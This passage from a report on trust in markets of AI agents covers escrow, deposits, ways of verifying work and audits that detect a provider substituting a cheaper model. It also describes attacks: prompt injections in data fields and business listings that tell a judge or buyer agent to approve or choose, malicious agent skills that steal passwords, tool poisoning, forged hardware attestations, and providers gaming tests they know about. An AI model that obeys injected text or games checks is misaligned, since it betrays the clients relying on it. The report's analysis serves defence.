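2. A does not trust the retailer, so it sends its message in round n only if it already has enough to collect the $40.
3. A therefore had the $40 after an earlier round, when the retailer still had no usable table. A could have stopped there, so the protocol was not fair.

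A third party can collect the money and the customer table, check both and then forward them. Pagnia and colleagues note that this party must be honest and must eventually answer every request. They also note that one party can handle the exchange while another checks the goods. A program on a blockchain is well suited to handling the exchange, because it can hold money and follow published rules, but it is not suited to checking the table.

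They also say that if a third party can take an item back, its owner should send it first. Escrow therefore starts with the client's payment, because a third party can return the $40 but can't take back a table the retailer has already copied.

### Calling the third party only in a dispute

Asokan, Shoup and Waidner, in *Optimistic Fair Exchange of Digital Signatures*, designed a protocol in which the third party does nothing unless someone cheats or crashes. It lets two parties swap digital signatures, such as one that authorises a payment and one that grants a ticket:

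1. Each party encrypts its signature so that only the third party can open it. It sends this to the other party with a proof that the right signature is inside.
2. Each party checks the proof it received, and then they exchange the signatures themselves.
3. If one party fails to send its signature, the other can go to the third party, which either completes the exchange using the encrypted copy or cancels it.

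This makes the third party cheaper to run, and neither side can keep the other waiting indefinitely. But Chadha, Mitchell and colleagues proved in *Contract Signing, Optimism, and Advantage* that in any fair and timely protocol of this kind, a party that delays calling the third party gives its opponent an advantage. For a while, the opponent alone can decide whether the deal goes ahead, so a provider could use that time to look for a better offer.

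The method works for signatures because one can prove mathematically that a sealed message contains a valid signature. There is no comparable proof that a sealed table is clean, so someone has to inspect the data to settle a dispute over data cleaning. Pagnia and colleagues warn that a promise such as "high performance" is too vague to verify, and that a provider can easily fool a test it knows about. For example, if a provider knows that the client checks a text by searching for certain keywords, it can string those keywords together. Likewise, if provider C knew which 200 rows the retailer had planted as a test, it could pass by cleaning only those rows.

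### One job under ERC-8183

Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ERC-8183*, drafted an Ethereum standard for escrow between agents. It adds an evaluator, a party that decides whether the provider gets paid. A job for the retailer would go as follows:

1. The retailer's agent creates a job that names provider C, an evaluator and a deadline.
2. The two sides agree on a price, and the client deposits $40 in the escrow program. From then on it cannot withdraw the money by itself.
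3. C cleans the table, delivers it outside the blockchain and submits a short code that identifies the file.
4. The evaluator inspects the work and approves or rejects it.
5. Approval releases the $40 to C, minus any fees. Rejection returns all of it to the client. If the evaluator does nothing before the deadline, anyone can trigger a refund.

Crapis and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious evaluator can approve or reject any work, and the standard has no appeal. The client may act as its own evaluator, so it can take a good table and refuse to pay. An evaluator that works for C can approve a botched table. Honest providers also go unpaid if a lazy evaluator misses the deadline. The evaluator can also be a program that verifies a proof or reads a result from ERC-8004's validation registry, but this helps only with work that a program can judge.

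The sample code published with the draft pays the evaluator a percentage of the price on approval and nothing on rejection, which gives the evaluator a reason to approve bad work. The code also omits a check, required by the draft, that makes the deposit fail if the price has changed since the client agreed to it. A provider could therefore raise the price just before the client pays, up to the amount the client has authorised the program to take.

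C puts up no money of its own, so it risks only its payment. If fees take 10% of the price, C receives $36 for an approved table and has $6 left after doing the work honestly. Cheating saves C $30, so escrow alone deters cheating only if the evaluator catches a botched table with a probability of at least 30/36, or 83%. Without fees, the threshold would be 75%.

Escrow of this kind is already in use. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* describes the Agent Commerce Protocol, in which clients' x402 payments go into one shared escrow program. The program pays the provider after deducting platform and evaluator fees, or refunds the client if the job fails or expires. In the public discussion of *ERC-8183*, one developer called another's system the first production deployment of the standard they knew of.

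### How large a deposit deters cheating

A deposit from the provider can make up for a weak check. Let P be the price, G the amount the provider saves by cheating, q the chance that the evaluator catches it, and D the deposit it then forfeits. Honest work earns P − G. Cheating earns P if it succeeds and costs D if it fails, for an average of (1 − q)P − qD. Leaving out fees, honesty pays at least as well when

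D ≥ G/q − P

If the client pays in advance and cannot get its money back, the provider keeps P either way and the deposit must be at least G/q. For C, P is $40 and G is $30:

| Chance of detection | Deposit with escrow | Deposit with payment in advance |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | None | $33 |
| 75% | None | $40 |
| 50% | $20 | $60 |
| 25% | $80 | $120 |
| 10% | $260 | $300 |
| 1% | $2,960 | $3,000 |

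Each job in progress needs its own deposit. If C takes on ten tables a day and each check takes 14 days, a $20 deposit per table ties up $2,800.

Larger deposits also make mistakes by the evaluator more costly. If it rejects good work with probability f, the required deposit becomes G/(q − f) − P, and an honest provider sometimes loses both its payment and its deposit. Honest work remains profitable only if

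q/f > P/(P − G)

For C the right-hand side is 4, so the evaluator must catch cheating more than four times as often as it rejects good work. If it catches 10% of botched tables and wrongly rejects 5% of good ones, the deposit would have to be $560 to remove the incentive to cheat, and C would lose an average of $20 on every honest job. With a check that inaccurate, no deposit can both deter cheating and let C profit from honest work.

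Evaluators can put up deposits too. A participant in the discussion of *ERC-8183* described a system that assigns evaluators partly at random, so the client cannot choose a friendly one, and takes money from those that perform badly. The participant noted that the loss has to exceed the gain from corruption. If C could offer an evaluator up to $30 to approve a cosmetic edit, and others expose one corrupt verdict in ten, the evaluator needs at least $300 at stake.

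### Why one-cent payments cannot support an evaluator

The median x402 payment is one cent. An evaluator that charged 5% of that would receive a twentieth of a cent, which is unlikely to cover the cost of checking the work. One team testing *ERC-8183* replaced the percentage with a fixed fee for small jobs, but a fee large enough to cover the check may exceed the price of the job.

The escrow also costs too much. A job takes at least five transactions: creating it, setting the price, depositing the money, submitting the work and giving the verdict. If each cost as much as posting a rating on Base, about $0.0027, the five would cost $0.0135.

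A client that buys many small answers can check a random sample instead. Suppose each answer sells for one cent and costs the provider 0.75 cents to produce, and a completely reliable check costs two cents. Checking every answer would triple the client's costs, but checking one in 100 adds only 2%. By the escrow formula, the provider must lose 74 cents, on top of its payment, for each bad answer the client finds. The client would find about ten of every 1,000 bad answers, so the provider needs at least $7.40 on deposit to cover that many. This works for a provider and client that deal with each other repeatedly, but not for a single one-cent purchase from a stranger.

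### Four ways to check a job

The deposit formula takes q as given, but in practice q depends on how the evaluator checks the work and on what the check can show.

| Method | What it establishes | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-execution | Another run gives the same result | About as much as the job, or less for a sample | Results vary between runs; both runs may make the same mistake |
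| Zero-knowledge proof | A particular program produced this output from this input | Far more computing than the job, for a large model | The program itself may be bad; the proof software may have bugs |
| Trusted hardware | A genuine chip ran a particular program in a protected area | A smaller slowdown, plus special equipment | Physical attacks; bugs in the program |
| Language model as judge | Only that the judge approved | Usually the price of a few model calls | Errors; text that manipulates the judge |

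Some designs, such as *TessPay* (2026), would release payment only when evidence of the work passes explicit tests, so they can be no more reliable than those tests.

#### Re-execution

An evaluator could clean 200 randomly chosen rows again and compare the results with C's table. If the cost is proportional to the number of rows, this costs about three cents. The sample has an 87% chance of including at least one wrong row if 1% of the rows in C's table are wrong, and an 18% chance if only 0.1% are. Wrong merges are harder to find than misspelt towns, because the evaluator has to compare each sampled row with the rest of the table.

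Re-execution works best for programs that always give the same result. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so two runs may differ even when the provider is honest. The evaluator then has to judge whether the difference matters, and re-execution was meant to avoid that judgement.

#### Zero-knowledge proofs

A provider can prove, without revealing a model's internal numbers, or weights, that the model produced a particular answer. This would rule out secretly using a different model, even for a single answer. But such a proof, like an attestation, would not show that the work was any good.

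*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes the extra computing as substantial for large language models. One system, zkLLM (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024), took just under 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights. That wait might be acceptable for a high-value decision, but it would be too long for a routine request.

#### Trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area that even the server's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The chip signs an attestation of which program is running, and the client checks the signature. Cai and colleagues consider this a promising way to prove which model a provider uses, with less slowdown than cryptographic proofs. But the provider has to install the equipment and agree to use it.

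In 2025, research teams demonstrated several attacks, including Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, that use inexpensive devices connected between a server's processor and its memory. Some of these attacks extracted the secret keys used to sign attestations, which let the researchers forge attestations. TEE.fail worked on current Intel and AMD server technology with equipment that cost less than $1,000. The manufacturers generally do not intend their designs to protect against physical attacks.

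In an open market, the provider the client wants to check may also have physical access to the server. At $30 a table, C would recover $1,000 in equipment costs after 34 cosmetic edits. The attacks are less concerning when C rents a server in a large company's data centre, but the client must then trust that company and needs evidence of where the server is.

#### A language model as judge

A language model can assess questions that no formal test covers, such as whether two similar records belong to the same customer. But the work comes from a party that wants it approved. C could use a company-name field to insert an instruction to approve the table, and a poorly safeguarded model might follow it.

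Judges can fail badly even without such an instruction. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), Zheng, Pang and colleagues built a "null model" that gave the same irrelevant answer to every question. The answer's format confused the judge model, and the null model achieved a win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a widely used test. Newer judges may resist this trick, but attackers can keep trying new ones.

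Using several judges can help. One developer in the discussion of *ERC-8183* tested an evaluator that consulted Claude, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek. Two approved the work and one found the evidence insufficient, so the evaluator rejected it. If all three must approve and each rejects good work 10% of the time, independently of the others, honest providers lose 27% of their payments. C would then lose 84 cents on an average honest job. A majority rule would reject only 2.8% of good work, but a provider could get bad work approved by fooling two of the models.

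### Catching a provider that substitutes a cheaper model

Clients that buy access to a language model can test the provider as a whole instead of checking every answer. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) collected about ten answers per prompt from each service and compared them with answers from the genuine model. Of 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, 11 gave measurably different answers, so their clients did not get exactly the model that Meta had released. This does not prove fraud, because a provider may have compressed the model to save memory or added a hidden watermark.

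In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of questions correctly on a medical test through Google's official service, but about 37% through each of the three shadow APIs examined.

#### How providers avoid detection

Asking a model to identify itself proves little. Cai and colleagues got models to misidentify themselves by adding one sentence to the models' instructions. They also trained classifiers to distinguish the text of full models from that of compressed versions, but the classifiers did no better than guessing.

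A provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model, or use the cheaper model for only a small share of requests. The probabilities a model assigned to its words are stronger evidence than the text alone, but Cai and colleagues found in March 2025 that several large providers did not supply them.

#### An audit that allows for honest differences

Honest providers run the same model with different settings, so a sensitive test may accuse them of fraud. *API-TAIL*, from TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses this problem for models whose weights are public:

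1. The auditor sends 200 varied prompts and collects one answer to each.
2. It runs the claimed model on its own computer and measures how surprising each answer is to that model. For each word or part of a word, let s be the surprise (the negative logarithm of its probability), H the surprise the model would expect on average and σ² the variance. The answer's score is z = Σ(s − H)/√Σσ².
3. It adjusts the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, until the scores centre on zero. This removes most of the effect of the provider's settings, which shift all the answers together.
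4. It counts the answers that still score above 3 and flags the provider if there are more than honest settings would normally produce.

An audit costs less than 16 cents in provider charges and takes two to eight minutes on a graphics processor. Across 26 services that the researchers treated as honest, the highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%. The table shows how often an audit caught a provider that advertised Qwen3.8-27B but used another model for 10% of requests.

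| Model used instead | Answers of up to 30 tokens | Answers of up to 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from an independent host | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 42% | 0% |

With the same allowance for honest settings, Gao and colleagues' method caught none of the 10% substitutions on the short answers. The test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), which checks how each answer ranks among answers the auditor generates itself, also caught none.

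As the bottom row of the table shows, API-TAIL never detected the previous release of the same model when it came from the developer's own platform and gave longer answers. Doubling the number of requests did not help. The same release was much easier to detect from another host, so the way a host runs a model may hide a substitution.

Repeating an audit helps when each one has some chance of catching the cheat. In the short-answer test with the independent host, one audit caught the substitution 33% of the time, and the highest false-alarm rate for an honest provider was 3.5%. If ten audits are independent, they will flag the cheat at least once 98% of the time, but they will also flag the honest provider with the highest false-alarm rate at least once 30% of the time. Requiring two flags lowers these figures to 89% and 4.6%. A market should therefore investigate after one flag rather than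 take the provider's deposit.

API-TAIL's tests used simulated mixtures of real answers, not providers trying to evade it. Outsiders also cannot run it on models such as GPT or Claude, because they do not have the weights.

### A capable model as the intermediary

Some deals require private information from both sides. The retailer might want to know whether A can handle its table before revealing any customer records, while A might not want to reveal its methods. Cryptographic methods can compute a joint answer from secret inputs, but they become very slow for tasks that require a large model's judgement.

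Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues proposed an alternative in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible with Cryptography* (2025). Both parties would give their private information to a language model that acts as the third party. They call the arrangement a Trusted Capable Model Environment, and it has three main requirements:

- The model must be capable enough for the task, and both parties must trust it to follow the agreed instructions.
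- The environment must control what goes in and what comes out, for example by allowing only "yes" or "no" as an answer.
- The model must keep nothing from one session to the next.

In one example, research groups want to find out whether they are working on the same idea without describing it to each other. A human referee could do this, but would remember what they had read. The paper also shows that models can already solve some simple versions of classic cryptographic problems. The best-known problem of this type is to find out which of two millionaires is richer without revealing either one's wealth.

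The main limitation is that the guarantee depends on how the model behaves, whereas cryptography offers a mathematical proof. A model can misunderstand a question, and one party can include text designed to manipulate it. Both parties also need evidence that the agreed model is running without hidden instructions. Trusted hardware is the obvious source of that evidence, so the 2025 physical attacks on such hardware are also a concern here.

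Restricting the output limits leaks but does not prevent them. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one number among a million, and the parties can remember the answers even if the model retains nothing. The environment therefore has to limit the number of questions as well as the length of each answer.

### ARIA's Scaling Trust programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, is paying for work on several of these tools. ARIA's *Scaling Trust Call for proposals* (2026) describes a £49.8 million programme to help agents deal securely with one another in untrusted environments. The programme funds open-source tools, basic research and a testing ground called the Arena.

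ARIA's programme thesis, *Scaling Trust* (2026), aims to let agents make contracts with one another securely and without intermediaries. These contracts include security protocols as well as legal agreements. In one example, a lender's agent reads a customer's financial history, makes a decision and then proves that it has deleted the data. That proof would work only if the data had never left a protected program, because otherwise nobody could prove that no other copy exists. ARIA suggests using trusted hardware when little is at stake. For more important deals, it prefers cryptography where the computation is small or the parties can accept the overhead.

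#### A pilot result

In one of several short studies that ARIA funded before the main programme, Samuele Marro and his colleagues had language-model agents negotiate contracts and then write them as programs on a blockchain. In *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, Marro reports that the agents could produce useful contracts and enforce them this way. The article is a short interview that gives no success rates, so it doesn't show how reliable the approach is. Marro also describes such enforcement as impossible to undermine. That may be true of the payment rules, but someone still has to report whether the work was good.

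#### Work still to come

ARIA's *Funded projects* lists seven teams that are building tools. Marro leads one that is working on automated design of the rules for how agents interact. Davide Crapis, a co-author of ERC-8183, leads another.

The Arena will be a physical site in the UK where agents run organisations in a small economy, make payments, operate machines and sell real products, according to ARIA's *Scaling Trust* page. Some teams will try to run successful organisations, while "red teams" earn rewards for finding weaknesses. In its call for proposals, ARIA set aside an initial £8 million for prizes and planned to score agents on both the tasks they complete and the security rules they follow. The Arena could produce better evidence than most earlier tests, in which designers chose the attacks on their own systems. ARIA originally hoped to open it in the third quarter of 2026, but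 its *Scaling Trust* funding page now gives an opening date of early 2027.

#### Can proofs replace intermediaries?

The Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI), which announced a £2.4 million ARIA grant on 9 November 2026, is testing whether cryptographic proofs would let agents verify claims based on confidential records and reach agreements that they otherwise would not. CCTI's *Trust infrastructure for AI agents* gives the example of a manufacturer's agent considering an unfamiliar supplier. The supplier claims to meet the specification, have a low carbon footprint and be financially stable, but the records behind these claims are confidential. Human auditors can check them, but too slowly and expensively for agents that negotiate with many suppliers.

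The centre plans to use attestations to link data to its sources, then build proofs from that data that reveal nothing beyond the claim being proved. This would reduce the need for an auditor to see every record, but a proof about emissions is only as reliable as the meter that measured them. Someone still has to install the meter, vouch for it and notice if the supplier tampers with it.

Proofs also cannot remove the need for a third party in the exchange. Even and Yacobi's argument still applies when the supplier has proved its claims, because one side has to hand over its goods or money first. A blockchain program could hold the payment, but it would then be the intermediary.

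## Platforms and registries run by one operator

A company can be the trusted intermediary, as eBay and Amazon have been for decades. The company admits sellers, ranks them and expels those that cheat. Such a market is not fully open, because one party decides who may take part. Reid and colleagues treat it as a separate case called "federated governance", in which organisations send their agents into a shared environment under agreed rules.

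### What a central operator can do

An operator sees every job on its platform, including the ones nobody rates. It can ask a provider's owner for company documents and bank account details, and keep them private. It can reverse a payment when new evidence appears, which an escrow program can't do once it has released the money. It can also remove a provider for all clients at once, whereas users of an open protocol must each decide whom to avoid.

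These powers work best together. Suppose provider C botches ten tables a day and clients take 14 days to notice. An operator that pays providers 14 days after delivery would hold $5,600 of C's money when the first complaint arrived. It could refund the clients, and its check on owners would make it harder for C to come back. The delay would also tie up honest providers' money. If A cleaned ten tables a day, it would always have spent $4,200 on jobs the operator had not yet paid for.

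### Evidence from eBay and Amazon

*The Value of Reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) measured how much a seller's good record is worth. An established dealer in vintage postcards sold matched lots under his usual name and under new names. Buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more for the lots sold under his usual name. In a smaller test, one or two negative comments on a new name made no difference to what buyers would pay.

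On a $40 cleaning job, 8.1% is $3.24. If C could return under a new name and δ were 0.9, the premium it would lose on all later jobs would have a present value of about $29, slightly less than the $30 it gains from one cosmetic edit. If the operator could keep C out for good, C would lose all its future profit. The experiment involved one dealer and human bidders, so the 8.1% may not apply to software agents. But a provider that can cheat and rejoin still loses only the difference between an established provider's income and a newcomer's.

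Ratings on eBay were also inflated. In *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets*, Nosko and Tadelis (2015) found that the average seller had more than 99% positive ratings, partly because many unhappy buyers left no rating. They divided each seller's positive ratings by its total sales, so sales without a rating lowered the seller's score. When eBay ranked sellers with high scores higher in some buyers' search results, those buyers were more likely to return. In *Canary in the E-commerce Coal Mine*, Masterov, Mayer and Tadelis (2015) found that complaints in buyers' messages to sellers after a purchase helped to predict which buyers would stop using eBay.

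Only the operator could see those messages and unrated sales. This advantage may be smaller with software agents, which can report on every job automatically and may pay on a public ledger. But automatic reports don't help if the client can't tell that its table is botched. Missing feedback is also common in registries for agents. *After the Party* (2026) found that 78% of the listings on ClawHub, the registry for OpenClaw agents, had no stars and no comments.

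*The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) studied about 1,500 Amazon products whose sellers recruited reviewers through private Facebook groups. A reviewer bought the product, gave it five stars and received a refund from the seller outside Amazon. Ratings and sales rose briefly. When sellers stopped buying reviews, average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews grew. Amazon deleted many of the fake reviews, but on average only after more than 100 days.

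This evidence applies most directly to multi-agent environments. The operator records a genuine purchase, but the refund happens outside the platform, so proof of payment doesn't expose the fraud. A provider could do the same with software clients, without recruiting people.

### Malicious skills

Agents now get many of their abilities from shared registries. An agent skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to carry out a task. It runs on the client's side with the client's access, so a malicious skill can steal passwords as well as do bad work. One stock-analysis skill, for example, sent all its requests through an attacker-controlled server.

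In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 98,380 skills from two registries that did no vetting. They searched the skills' instructions and scripts for suspicious patterns and found 4,287 candidates. They ran each candidate in an isolated container with fake passwords and keys as bait, and recorded its network traffic and file access. Two researchers then reviewed the 762 that behaved suspiciously and confirmed 157 as malicious.

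Three more studies combined an automated search with human review: *MalSkills* (2026), *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), and *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026).

| Study | Source of skills | Skills | Confirmed malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Two unvetted registries, January | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |
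| *MalSkills* | Seven registries | 150,108 | 400 | 0.27% |
| Zhao and colleagues | ClawHub, April | 66,157 | 627 | 0.95% |
| Etteib and colleagues | Three registries | 134,934 | 131 | 0.10% |

These shares are minimums, because the researchers reviewed only skills that their tools had flagged. Etteib and colleagues also excluded 121 disputed cases. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) points out another bias: registries may have removed malicious skills before researchers collect their data. The shares are also of listings, not installations, so they don't show how often clients were harmed.

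Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) reported a much higher figure in *Beyond Maliciousness*, where language models judged 5.4% of 6,309 listings malicious or suspicious. But the researchers had not finished checking those judgments by hand, and about a third of the listings with any sign of a threat were hacking tools, which may have legitimate uses.

Most malicious skills come from very few publishers. One actor was behind 54% of Liu and colleagues' cases, and two publishers accounted for 552 of the 627 malicious skills on ClawHub. Without those two, about 0.11% of ClawHub's skills would have been malicious. Verifying owners and limiting how fast new accounts can publish might therefore prevent more harm than a better scanner, at least until attackers spread their skills over more accounts.

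### What screening caught and missed

Of the 400 malicious skills in *MalSkills*, 262 were in three registries that claimed to run security checks. ClawHub alone had 230.

*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes how ClawHub screens skills. The researchers work for ClawHub's operator, the OpenClaw Foundation, and for NVIDIA, which makes one of the scanners. VirusTotal runs about 70 antivirus engines, a second scanner looks for risky code, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector examines what a skill asks an agent to do. A language model then combines the results with other information about the skill and gives a verdict. At the end of May 2026, it had classified 206 of 67,453 skills as malicious and 25,504 as suspicious.

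The three scanners seldom agreed, and 82% of flagged skills had a flag from only one of them. Of the 206 malicious skills, VirusTotal flagged 150 and SkillSpector 14, while 50 had no flag. The results differ partly because antivirus engines look for known malware, while SkillSpector looks for excessive powers. The data can't show which scanner was right, because the released verdicts are all automated and the researchers have not yet published the human labels that exist for some malicious skills. The "suspicious" label also covers 38% of the registry, so it gives clients little help in choosing.

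Tests of the same scanner can give very different results. Cisco's Skill Scanner caught 93 of 97 malicious skills in the *MalSkills* benchmark, but also flagged 22 of 94 harmless ones. In Etteib and colleagues' test, it caught only 10 of 65, and another scanner, SkillSpector, caught 13. The *MalSkills* benchmark used known attacks, which should be easier to catch. Etteib and colleagues used skills that their own search had flagged, which favours their detector over the others.

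Registries remove malicious skills once they know about them. The two registries in Liu and colleagues' study removed all 157 malicious skills. By July, ClawHub had removed every malicious skill from the two main publishers that Zhao and colleagues identified. But removing a skill doesn't undo a password theft, and *Technical Report* (2026), on threats to agent skills, found that attackers republished malicious skills under new names.

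It is unclear how much screening before publication helps. Koc and colleagues describe checks before a skill enters ClawHub's catalogue, but Pandey and colleagues found no mandatory review in ClawHub's documentation. They also found no sign that the registries' different policies affected the share of threatening skills, but their samples weren't designed to measure this, so they could have missed a real effect.

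### Honest mistakes and silent changes

Many skills are risky without being malicious. Half of the listings Pandey and colleagues studied could run commands on the client's computer. Developers can list the tools a skill uses, but only 13% did, and 59% of those lists were incomplete. The list also doesn't restrict the skill. In at least one major agent, it only lets the agent use those tools without asking permission.

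Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, looked for accidental flaws in 48,682 ClawHub skills. They confirmed 315 in which text from a web page or email could run as a command. About half of the skills whose outside software they could check relied on a version with a known vulnerability, but an attacker could reach the vulnerable part in only 3% of those. A registry that treated every known vulnerability as urgent would spend most of its effort on ones that attackers couldn't reach.

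Registries of tool servers, which agents reach through MCP, have similar problems. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) analysed 10,121 servers and produced 27,123 reports of possible flaws. The researchers checked 150 of these reports and confirmed 124 in a sandbox. Some flaws appear only when an agent combines tools, for example by writing a file with one and running it with another.

Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, scanned the code of 14,353 servers in the official MCP registry. The scan found no obvious tool poisoning (instructions to the agent hidden in a tool's description), but it could have missed disguised instructions. After correcting for false alarms, Kraishan estimated that 7.6% of the servers had a serious weakness, most often accepting connections without checking who was calling.

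Kraishan also compared successive versions of 8,900 servers and found that 370 had moved to a different host while keeping the same name. Most of these moves were probably routine, but neither the registry nor a client could distinguish them from a takeover. The registry also keeps no record of what each tool does, so a server can change its tools after a client has approved it and, unlike a whitewasher, keep its name and good reputation.

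### When the operator is the cheat

An intermediary can also defraud its own clients, as some shadow APIs appear to do by substituting other models. *Real Money, Fake Models* found 17 of these services in use across 187 academic papers. The most popular of the 17 had obscure origins despite being associated with more than 58,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. The study's audit and Gao and colleagues' earlier tests suggest that dishonest access is a recurring problem, but their samples are too small to show how common it is across the whole market.

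Legitimate operators have conflicts of interest too. Suppose a marketplace takes a 10% fee, which is $4 per table, and a client who orders one table a week brings in $208 a year in fees. If removing C would lose the sale, the operator earns more by keeping C unless each botched table has more than a 1.9% chance of driving the client away. If half of clients notice the damage and half of those leave, the chance is 25% and the operator earns more by removing C. If one in ten notices and one in ten of those leaves, the chance is 1% and keeping C earns more. The operator has the least reason to remove C when bad work is hard to detect or clients find it hard to leave.

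Selling places in the ranking makes this worse. C earns $40 from a cosmetic edit and A earns $10 from careful work, so C can bid up to four times as much for first place. An operator can correct for this by weighting quality as well as price, but it then gives up some income from the highest bidders.

Lock-in gives the operator power over good providers. If A's record is worth $3.24 a job and A can't take it to another platform, the operator can raise its fee by nearly that much per job before A gains by leaving. Operators may also be reluctant to criticise what they list. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) reports that on one marketplace's safety scale, 82% of software-engineering skills were rated "Good", 18% "Average" and none "Poor". Those ratings may be accurate, but they give clients little warning.

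### Four remedies

#### Public logs

An operator can publish every listing, change, verdict and removal in a log that allows no deletions. The operator computes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each entry, combines the hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one remains. Anyone with that final hash can check whether an entry is in the log. For a registry of 66,157 skills, the check uses about 17 other hashes. If the operator alters an old entry, the final hash changes. Clients have to compare their final hashes, because a dishonest operator could show them different logs.

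Such a log would help clients that have already installed a skill, because a permanent entry could tell them why it had disappeared. When Zhao and colleagues checked ClawHub in July, they could still identify only 23 of the 627 malicious skills in its records. Kraishan recommends recording tool definitions as well, and asking clients to approve any move to a new host. But a log shows only what the operator recorded, not whether a verdict was correct or a complaint was left out.

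#### Outside audit

The studies of skills are outside audits, and some were cheap. Etteib and colleagues spent an estimated $34 on the language model that judged their 134,934 skills, although human review added to the cost. They could do this because anyone can download the skills. An auditor of a paid marketplace would need the operator's private records of sales, refunds and rankings. An auditor that the operator chooses and pays also has a reason to be lenient.

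#### Several competing operators

Competition lets clients and providers leave an operator that overcharges or protects cheats. It also lets an expelled cheat move to another operator. *MalSkills* found malicious skills in all seven registries it covered. Operators could share their lists of expelled owners, but then one mistaken expulsion would shut an honest provider out of all of them. Letting good providers take their records with them would reduce lock-in if the new operator could verify those records.

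#### Liability

A law or contract could make the operator repay clients for unusable work. The operator would then quickly remove B, whose tables fail four times in five. But A's tables fail one time in ten even though it works carefully, so $40 refunds would average $4 a job, which is the operator's whole fee. The operator would have to charge more or recover the money from A. It would also have reason to refuse newcomers. In the earlier market, where only 27% of tables from unknown providers were usable, refunds would average $29.20 a job.

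### For and against a central operator

Supporters can point out that somebody has to act when a provider cheats. Registry operators removed hundreds of malicious skills within months, including everything from the two worst publishers, while nobody can delete a false rating from ERC-8004. An operator can investigate an ambiguous complaint, refund a client and change its defences without telling attackers how they work. It can also make new identities harder to create by checking owners, which no scoring formula can do. Clients don't have to judge evidence themselves, and failing them would damage the operator's reputation.

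Opponents can reply that the same power means the operator's mistakes and bad incentives affect everyone on the platform. Registries with security checks still distributed malicious skills, and outsiders found many of them. An operator that keeps its sales data and ranking rules secret can favour whoever pays it most, and a provider it wrongly expels may lose both its income and its record. The evidence of quick removals also comes mainly from registries of downloadable skills, where the operator loses little by removing a listing. It doesn't show that a marketplace would be as quick to expel a provider that brings in a large share of its fees.

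## How language-model agents use and misuse trust information

A client can receive an accurate trust score and still hire the wrong provider. The clients in Huynh's simulations chose providers by fixed formulas, and the retailer also follows a fixed rule, hiring only when p exceeds 0.4. A provider's description of itself can't affect these choices, because the programs never read it.

A language-model agent reads everything together. Suppose the registry returns these two entries for the data-cleaning job:

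- Provider A: trust score 0.79 from 100 jobs. "We clean customer tables."
- Provider B: trust score 0.25 from 10 jobs. "Rated #1 by 50,000 clients. Independently certified for accuracy."

The model receives both the scores and B's boast as text. It has to work out that the scores came from the registry and the boast from B, decide how much weight each deserves, and ignore any sentence phrased as an order. No formula determines its choice, which may change if the entries swap places.

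*SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in agent commerce, contrasts language-model agents with older trading programs, which followed preset rules. Software already made payments, according to the survey, but combining this with open-ended reasoning, untrusted tools and attacks written in ordinary language is new. Open-ended reasoning also has advantages, since an agent can read a complaint and judge whether it matters for the job at hand.

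Experimenters sometimes help the agent use trust information. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), the buyer's instructions warn that advertisements may mislead, recommend using seller ratings and include a table for calculating the expected gain. An owner who writes only "find someone to clean this table" gives the agent none of this help.

### Magentic Marketplace

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built mostly at Microsoft. Some agents represent customers, and others represent businesses, either Mexican restaurants or contractors. A customer's agent searches a directory, exchanges messages with businesses, receives offers and pays for one.

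Each customer wants one to three items and one or two features, such as outdoor seating. A complete order is worth twice the average price of the items, and an incomplete one is worth nothing. If the items cost $11 on average, a customer who pays $9 gains $13 when the order is complete, but loses $9 when the restaurant lacks the outdoor seating they wanted.

The larger markets had 100 customers and 300 businesses. When the researchers gave each customer's agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result. With an ordinary text search, going from three results to 100 reduced customers' total gains by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw. An intermediary that draws up a good shortlist may therefore help more than one that lists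 every honest provider.

#### False claims in descriptions

The researchers compared an honest business description with five manipulative ones:

- Fake credentials, such as a listing in the Michelin guide.
- Fake popularity, with an invented review and a claim of 50,000 satisfied customers.
- Fear, with warnings of food poisoning at nearby restaurants.
- A basic prompt injection, which is text disguised as an instruction to the agent, here to always choose this restaurant.
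- A stronger injection, with a fake emergency alert that one competitor had closed after an outbreak and that others were under FBI investigation.

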